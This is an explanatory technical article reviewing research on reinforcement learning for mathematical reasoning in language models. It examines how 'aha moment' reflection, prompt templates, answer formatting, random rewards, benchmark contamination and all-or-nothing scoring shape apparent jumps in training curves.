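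Many of these reflections didn't help. In answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some reflections confirmed a correct answer or fixed a wrong one, but others turned a correct answer into a wrong one or repeated themselves without reaching a correct answer. The researchers called the latter two kinds superficial self-reflection. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflection phrases appeared in wrong answers. That comparison doesn't include the accuracy of answers without such phrases, so it can't show whether reflecting made the model more or less likely to succeed.

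The later paper also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH problems in R1-Zero's template and counted a reflection only when both a phrase search and GPT-4o-mini detected one. They found what they called a decent amount of reflection. In one answer, about Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

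This is the most direct evidence about R1-Zero, and it supports amplification because the starting model already reflected and R1-Zero did so more often. But the study counts a problem if any of its eight answers contains a reflection, so even if only 2% of answers did, about 15% of problems would count. The phrase list also omits "wait", so the counts don't measure how common that word was before the late spike that DeepSeek plotted.

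### Reflection during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the checkpoints problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, each with a solution containing deliberate errors that led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. Unlike the injected-error test on OLMo-3, this test supplied the marker and scored the final answer.

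In 231 of 240 combinations of a checkpoint and a dataset, the model recovered from at least one faulty solution. A harder version used the model's own faulty solutions to problems that every checkpoint of its size had failed, and the model recovered at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. Requiring only one success is a weak test, since the largest dataset had 9,070 items. The study also counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the text never mentions an error.

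When the errors came from outside the model, accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six datasets. When the errors were the model's own, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 for accuracy and from 0.49 to 0.88 for explicitly acknowledging an error. With more pretraining, checkpoints therefore improved more consistently at acknowledging their own errors than at correcting them.

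Part of this performance came from the added word. On a set of grade-school problems, Essential AI compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose with pretraining even when nothing was added. The results for "Wait," fitted a simple mixture of the other two conditions:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

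Here e is the share of answers that openly acknowledge an error, acc_told is the accuracy when the added text admits a mistake, and acc_none is the accuracy of answers without open acknowledgment when nothing is added. Answers that openly acknowledged an error were about as accurate as those given after the added text admitted the mistake.

Without prompting, OLMo-2 seldom starts a correction with "wait". Kou and colleagues found the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter base model's ordinary answers. A base model may therefore be able to correct errors when prompted but rarely try to, which leaves reinforcement learning few attempts to reinforce.

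### Teaching the behaviors first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model needs to verify and backtrack at the start. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same PPO recipe for 250 steps. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

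The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining (working back from the target number). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of them than the smaller Llama but still backtracked little.

The researchers then primed Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviors. They compared several kinds of examples, and also tried further pretraining on mathematical web pages:

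| What Llama learned from before RLVR | Result on Countdown after RLVR |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought, or placeholder text as long as the real chains | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that display backtracking, alone or with other behaviors | Large gains, up to or beyond Qwen's level |
| Solutions with all four behaviors but wrong final answers | Same as with correct solutions |
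| Web mathematics rich in the behaviors | About the same as Qwen |
| Web mathematics with few of the behaviors | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result shows that room to write more wasn't enough for Llama. The result with wrong answers suggests that priming gave Llama a habit of searching, and that the reward then selected the searches that succeeded. The priming solutions didn't need to be correct because the checker would later filter Llama's answers.

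When the priming examples contained all four behaviors, RLVR strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. The latter two persisted when the examples paired either one with backtracking alone.

The web-page experiment is better evidence of why base models differ. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from mathematical pretraining datasets and found little verification or backtracking. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one with many examples of these behaviors and one with few. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets into the same format, so a difference in format can't be why only the first set helped.

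The researchers call the behaviors necessary for improvement, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Countdown rewards repeated attempts more than most tasks do, and all the training runs used 3-billion-parameter models. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B both verified much more often after training, without priming. A low starting rate may therefore be sufficient if the run is long enough or the model uses the behavior well when it appears.

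Qwen's change around step 30 also shows that a visible shift can occur in a model that already has the relevant behaviors. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same game with GRPO and saw answer length fall until step 88 and then surge. Their reward gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. At first, the model could most easily increase its reward by finishing within the token limit and formatting its answer properly, so training suppressed long, wrong answers. After that, it could increase its reward further only by answering correctly, which it did by trying more combinations.

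The base model had already made repeated attempts, so the change at step 88 didn't require a new behavior. Length also isn't a reliable sign of reflection. In another run, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answers became shorter until about update 1,700 and then longer, but the number of reflection phrases didn't follow that pattern.

### Where "wait" comes from

Most reports of an "aha moment" point to the word "wait", and Kou and colleagues traced its use through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models without the word, which they counted as absent if a model wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed near absent in 17 of the 18 runs.

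| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | below 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RL-Zero | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
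| MiMo-7B, RL-Zero | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO after fine-tuning on "Wait," | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

(The RL-Zero figures for OLMo-3 are averages over six sampling seeds, so they differ slightly from the single-seed figures given earlier. Some of the accuracy gains are inflated because the base model scored poorly with the template used.)

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. If Hu and colleagues' chart of the acceleration near step 680 is for this model, nearly all of the reflection markers behind the acceleration were probably words other than "wait", such as "however,".

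The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin what looked like real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The trained model still used the word when the researchers changed the sampling settings, although the rate was as low as 0.14 with some seeds. They suspect the behavior was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data.

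Even a behavior that appears only once in 434,190 tokens would appear about 230 times in a training run that generates 100 million tokens, giving RL examples to reinforce. But the starting model can't be the whole explanation. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe, the frequency of "wait" rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, although accuracy doubled.

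Other models began using "wait" when developers trained them on reasoning traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from base models that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly begins sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In OLMo-3, the word's frequency stayed at about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens through pretraining and rose a hundredfold during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces. This timing doesn't show which documents caused the increase, and the model's ability to solve MATH-500 problems also appeared during mid-training.

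#### What reinforcement learning did to the word

When a base model already used "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it did so depended on the recipe. After 400 steps with the recipe used by OLMo-3's developers, the model wrote "wait" at 1.58 times the base model's rate. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for the same number of steps with their GRPO recipe, without a KL penalty, and the rate fell to 0.81 times the original. Both recipes rewarded the final answer, so RLVR does not automatically increase the use of "wait", even in a model that already uses the word.

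In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in more than 3 million tokens, even though its accuracy had nearly doubled. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the token limit and received no reward, so training might have removed the word by favoring short answers. But the word also disappeared when they raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192 and counted only finished answers.

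When the neutral opener "Next," replaced "Wait,", about 12% of it survived reinforcement learning. Training therefore removed both openers, but "Wait," more completely. In the Countdown experiments, by contrast, backtracking survived and grew. A plausible reason is that the Countdown examples taught Llama to abandon failed attempts, which helped it find answers, while the seeded "Wait," was attached to solutions that were already correct. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

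The form of "wait" changed in OLMo-3's RL-Zero run too. The share of occurrences written as "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as the model increasingly wrote phrases such as "Wait no". Sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repeated forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common. The model dropped the comma between steps 1,000 and 1,900, which Kou and colleagues interpret as a shift to a new level rather than a gradual trend.

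They sampled only one checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken hundreds of updates. It also may not reflect any change in reasoning, since "wait" still began a sentence about 89% of the time. The comma became more common in a related OLMo-3 model that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the loss was specific to one run. In that run, a search for "wait," with the comma, like the one used for Open-Reasoner-Zero, would have increasingly undercounted the word.

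Newer base models make it harder to repeat the original test. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait", at rates from 0.93 per 1,000 tokens in the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.96 in the smallest. The developers' later training raised the rate in the two larger models and lowered it in the two smaller ones. A researcher who starts zero-RL from one of these models can study how training changes the model's use of "wait", but can't show that training created it.

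### Does the origin of a word say anything about behavior?

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues accept this and state that they measured the form of the language, not reflection itself. Their 17 runs therefore don't show that zero-RL left verification unchanged, and GPT-4o's labels showed a large increase in one of them, the Mistral-Small-24B run.

A model can also stop commenting on its checks during a single run while still making them. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen first commented on its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the target. A count of phrases would show verification declining in this run, although the model was still comparing its attempts with the target.

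But the objection also weakens DeepSeek's evidence for an "aha moment", which in the *Nature* version relies on the increased use of the word "wait". If the word's frequency depends on the reasoning traces in a model's training data and on the reinforcement learning recipe, a sudden increase doesn't establish that the model learned to reflect. In OLMo-3, the injected-error test found that "wait" was already linked to mistakes in the base model.

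The priming experiments and the test with faulty solutions give more direct evidence about behavior than word counts, which measure vocabulary. In both, relevant behavior was present before reinforcement learning.

### Having a skill and knowing when to use it

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, avoided relying on particular words by working with activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They wanted to know whether a trained model has new reasoning skills or uses the base model's skills at better moments. To separate the two, they built a hybrid model:

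1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a few recurring components. It sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, each with its own function in the reasoning.
2. For each category, they trained a vector, a set of numbers that the software can add to the base model's activations to induce that kind of reasoning. They optimized it to make the base model predict the trained model's next token at points where the two disagreed.
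3. The base model then wrote an answer while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two preferred different next tokens, the autoencoder identified the category from the trained model's activations, and the software added the matching vector to the base model's.

The vectors stand for skills that the base model can already perform, and the trained model decides when to use them. If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the trained model, the trained model's advantage was mostly in its timing. The measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

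$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the nine pairs used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Developers had trained one of its descendants with reinforcement learning alone, one by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (distillation), and one with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Trained model | GSM8K: base, hybrid, trained | Recovery | MATH-500: base, hybrid, trained | Recovery |
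|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 93.6% | 61.1%, 81.8%, 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 31.8% | 61.0%, 66.4%, 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B (both) | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 29.1% | 60.9%, 66.3%, 98.3% | 14.3% |

Recovery averaged about 76% across three benchmarks for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for fine-tuned models, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

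For the models trained only with reinforcement learning, the software added a vector at 5% to 12% of tokens. Control experiments on two of these models showed that the choice of category, vector and position all mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. Adding vectors at random positions eliminated the gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but left 28% in the larger one.

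However, the test doesn't completely separate skill from timing. The researchers trained the vectors to predict the trained model's tokens, so the vectors may carry some of what that model learned. The trained model also ran throughout the test to identify where to intervene. Low recovery for distilled models could mean that they learned new skills or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

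Even for reinforcement learning, the hybrid left much of the gain on harder problems unexplained. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered about 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of competition problems. The rest could come from new skills, combinations of skills that a single vector can't produce, or errors in the reconstruction.

The base Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than the base Qwen2.5-7B on both GSM8K (69.5% against 71.5%) and MATH-500 (61.1% against 63.9%). A model over four times as large is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the prompt or the way the model presented its answers probably lowered its score. Some of the gap that the hybrid closed may therefore have had little to do with reasoning.

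## How much of a sudden gain comes from prompts and scoring?

The low score of the base Qwen2.5-32B is an example of a common problem. A base model's measured accuracy depends on the prompt template and on whether the scoring program can find the answer, as well as on the model's mathematical ability. If the template or scorer suits the model badly, the training curve starts too low, and a steep early rise may only reflect ability the model already had.

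### Templates that hide ability

Liu and colleagues tested two untrained Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used R1-Zero's template, a template from Qwen's developers that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and the problem alone. They also tried prompting with four examples:

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, five-benchmark average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, five-benchmark average |
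|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Four examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Problem alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the problem, and none when the problem was put in R1-Zero's template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make any template unfamiliar. Llama and DeepSeek models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question when it came in R1-Zero's template. Template mismatch therefore explains steep rises in Qwen replications better than it explains the rise in R1-Zero itself.

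The researchers then trained the smaller model with Dr. GRPO under R1-Zero's template, Qwen's template and no template. Given a suitable set of training problems, it reached an average of about 40% in all three cases. Measured from the averages in the table, the gain was 32 points with R1-Zero's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with none. The improvement that appears to come from reinforcement learning is therefore more than four times as large with R1-Zero's template as with no template.

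With Qwen's template, training on grade-school problems worked best and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. A model can learn little competition mathematics from grade-school problems, so the training probably helped it use skills it already had.

This recovery can be quick. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts. With three of them, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% and converged to similar levels in runs of about 140 steps. On a chart covering as many steps as R1-Zero's, the recovery would take up about 1% of the width.

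Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is an extreme example of how much the prompt can affect a measured gain. Kou and colleagues measured a rise from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 using the prompt template from that model's training run, but noted that the base model scores low with it. The same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 35.8% elsewhere in their results and 61.1% in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid-model experiment. The trained model scored 95.8% in that experiment, a gain of about 35 points instead of 81. The improvement is still large, but more than half of the original rise depended on how the researchers tested the base model.

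Kou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base vary in the same way. The base model scored 71.2% in the comparison with General-Reasoner, which scored 79.0%. It scored 41.2% in the comparison with REF-Qwen3-4B, another model trained with GRPO, which scored 84.1%. The apparent gains are therefore 8 and 43 points, although the trained models' scores differ by only 5 points.

### Correct answers that score zero

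A scorer that looks for the answer in a box counts a response as wrong if the box is missing. Suppose that 5 of 8 rollouts on the earlier problem, 17 × 24, correctly work out 408. One puts it in a box, three write it in a plain sentence, and one reaches the token limit while still rechecking it. The scorer counts one success, so measured accuracy is 12.5%, although 62.5% of the rollouts found the right answer.

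The boxed rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, including the four that reached 408. The update therefore favors boxing the answer and finishing in time. If each round of sampling doubled the odds that a correct answer was readable, the score would pass 55% after five rounds even if the model got no better at multiplication.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, found that 70% of one fine-tuned model's answers lacked the line that the scorer reads. Extra training on the format cut this to 26%.

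But formatting alone can't explain the effect of prompts. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, one of which was meaningless Latin placeholder text:

| Text added to the problem | Readable answers | MATH-500 accuracy | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 78.9% | 49.4% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 72.1% | 55.8% | 77% |
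| SimpleRL-Zoo's instructions | 85.4% | 63.2% | 74% |
| Long, detailed instructions | 93.1% | 61.6% | 66% |
| Latin placeholder text | 84.1% | 68.8% | 82% |

The last column divides accuracy by the readable share, assuming that unreadable answers score zero. It ranges from 63% to 82%, whereas it would be constant if formatting were the only difference, so the prompt also affected how well the model solved the problems. The placeholder text gave the highest accuracy, although Shao and colleagues found that irrelevant text doesn't always help.

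Shao and colleagues also trained the model with only a format reward, which gave a score of 1 to any answer with something in a box. MATH-500 accuracy rose by 13.8 points. If the default prompt's unreadable answers had been right as often as its readable ones, repairing them all would have added about 13 points. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because training also changed how the model solved problems.

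In another run, the researchers rewarded any answer that didn't repeat a string more than ten times. This improved both Qwen2.5-Math models, which tend to repeat themselves, but did little for other models or made them worse.

### Random and wrong rewards

The main experiment in *Spurious Rewards* went further and removed or reversed the information about correctness. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps from the same starting accuracy of 49.4%:

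| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 points |
| Anything in a box | +13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Most runs improved markedly within the first 50 steps, so a steep early rise is not evidence that the model is learning from the reward.

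Other models responded less. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo-2 models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models mostly gained little or got worse when rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's frequent use of Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although no software ran the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps for most rewards, and more slowly for random ones. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 19.4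 points, because that model was worse at solving problems in code.

After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8%. The untrained model had scored 68.8% with placeholder text, and 69.0% in Liu and colleagues' test of the problem alone. Changing the prompt could therefore produce nearly all of the gain from random rewards. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, so roughly 10 points is a better estimate of the correctness signal's contribution than the reported 29.

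Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar criticism of *Spurious Rewards* and six other papers. They compared the papers' scores for models before RL with Qwen's official results and with standardized tests, and found that most of the papers reported baselines that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the properly tested base model. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the official scores used worked examples in the prompt. But they argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat the base model prompted with such examples.

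#### How can a random reward change a model?

Random rewards are equally likely to favor any rollout, so on average the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel. Clipping upsets this balance. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it removes upward pushes once a token's probability ratio ρ passes 1.2, and downward pushes once ρ falls below 0.8. The average push that remains is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

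where μ is a positive constant and ∇ρ is the direction that makes the token more likely. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so the remaining push can only raise it. A token at 0.02 meets a downward push as soon as it passes 0.024. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does often, which helps only if the habit is a good one.

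When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably. Runs with clipping removed from the code varied widely between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In a February 2026 revision, they made clipping the main explanation and added that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, cites researchers who argue that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also benefit. The review concludes that the question is open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

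The prompt can matter even when it contains no problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The same pattern appeared in an OLMo-2 model, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible reason is that the instruction led the models to produce mathematical reasoning, which random updates could then reinforce.

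### Test problems in the pretraining data

Qwen's strong response could also mean that it had memorized the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
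| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. This is strong evidence that the pretraining data contained test problems, which is known as contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are similar.

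To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model steadily improved and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step expressions, and these gains largely disappeared on 10-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

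Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500 and that general mathematical strength does not. The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. The arithmetic experiment removed contamination but also changed the type of problem and the reward, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long decimals. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by remembering answers alone.

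Results on newer problems support the warning about old benchmarks. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model scored so low before training if it had memorized the problems. The template may be part of the reason, since the untrained model scored much higher without one. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the clipping effect strengthens memorized answers because they already have high probabilities. Contamination and clipping may therefore both be part of the explanation.

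### Jumps that the chart creates or hides

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If each step is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 70% to 80% lifts the score by only 8 points, from 3% to 11%. Going from 80% to 90% adds 24 points, and from 90% to 99% adds 56.

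A graded score gives partial credit. Wu and colleagues used one in their arithmetic experiment because their model would rarely have earned an all-or-nothing reward, which can itself hold training back. For an answer a and a correct value b, their reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In one of their problems the correct value is about 8586.00036. An answer of 8586 fails an exact match but earns 0.9998 here, while 8600 earns about 0.5. Graded scores can also hide a real change, because learning to calculate the last decimals would raise this reward by only 0.0002.

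Widely spaced tests can make a rise that takes 50 steps look the same as one that takes a single step. Smoothing usually spreads a jump out, but it can also make a rise look steeper. Shao and colleagues averaged their curves over ten steps but left the starting point unsmoothed. If the average at an early point includes later, higher scores, the first segment of the curve looks steeper than the actual rise.

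Chance alone can produce a jump on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that nine models' pass@1 scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds for sampling the answers. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two tests of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the second score would be at least 10 points higher about 8% of the time.

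Repeating the test reduces this noise, but it doesn't show whether another training run would jump at the same step. Finding that out requires several training seeds, possibly many. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that about 11 seeds per condition are needed to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Researchers should plot each seed separately, because if every run jumps at a different step, their average rises smoothly and hides the jumps.

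### Controls for a suspected jump

Several of these effects can occur in the same run, so one control isn't enough:

| Possible cause | Control | Result if the cause explains the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Poor template | Test every checkpoint, including the base model, with several prompts and with the problem alone | The jump shrinks with the base model's best prompt |
| Unreadable answers | Rescore saved answers with a more flexible scorer | The base model's score rises and the jump shrinks |
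| Token limit | Test every checkpoint with the same, higher limit | Earlier checkpoints catch up |
| Habits unrelated to correctness | Train with random and format-only rewards | The same jump appears |
| Contamination | Use problems written after the data cutoff, and other model families | The jump disappears on new problems or in other models |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Plot partial credit or accuracy on each step | The curve rises gradually |
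| Chance | Sample more answers at closely spaced checkpoints and repeat the training with new seeds | The jump doesn't recur |

Learning the format is unlikely to explain the acceleration near step 680 in Open-Reasoner-Zero, because prompt-related gains in *Spurious Rewards* appeared within the first 50 to 150 steps, even though each step used fewer rollouts. The other controls still apply, particularly new training seeds and a test of whether reflection itself became more common, using labels that researchers have checked against human judgments.

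## Why does the reward on a problem stay flat and then jump?

A model might fail a problem for hundreds of steps and then begin to solve it. The reward stays flat at first partly because a problem the model always fails produces only zero-advantage groups. Learning the answer format can explain fast gains at the start of a run, but it doesn't explain this delayed improvement.

### How often a problem gives a signal

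If the model solves a problem with probability p and the group has n rollouts, the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every rollout succeeds and that every rollout fails.

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 16 | Mixed groups, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
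| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 rollouts will contain both correct and incorrect answers about once in every 63 times the problem appears. R1-Zero used groups of 16 but went through its training set only 1.6 times. Even if such a problem came up twice, it had only about a 3% chance of contributing to training.

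A problem that the model solves 99% of the time gives as little signal as one it solves 1% of the time. For a strong model, most uninformative problems are too easy. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each from gpt-oss-120b. The model had mixed results, with some answers right and some wrong, on only 12.2% of the problems. It failed 6.3% every time and solved the rest every time. In a smaller training experiment, training on 862 problems with mixed results produced a better model than training on the full set of 6,922 problems they came from.

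Whether a model ever solves a problem also depends on the token limit. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on problems that a weaker model didn't always solve. When they raised its limit from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000, the share it failed every time fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit at step 8,200, longer answers could finish, so some problems may have started giving a learning signal.

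### A toy model of one problem

Rare signals explain a plateau, but not why the rise after it is fast. A toy model with only two possible outcomes, a right answer and a wrong one, produces both. Suppose that a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of the right answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The plain policy gradient, without clipping or division by the standard deviation, moves θ at a rate equal to that slope. The success rate then changes at

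$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^2$$

When p is small, one factor of p(1 − p) is small because successes are rare, and the other because a given change in θ barely moves a probability near 0. Integrating gives the time needed to go from p₀ to p₁:

$$t = \left[\frac{2p-1}{p(1-p)} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

The success rate takes about 1,000 time units to rise from 0.1% to 10%, then about 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratio matters. After 500 units the success rate is still only 0.2%, and after 900 it is about 1%. On a chart of reward, this looks like a long flat line followed by a jump, although the same rule applies throughout.

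GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in this model. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^{1.5}$$

and the two stretches take about 58 and 11 units. This version assumes that the software knows the true standard deviation. In practice it has only the rewards in the group, and a group without a success gives no update whatever the divisor. Averaging over all possible groups of 16 lengthens the plateau again:

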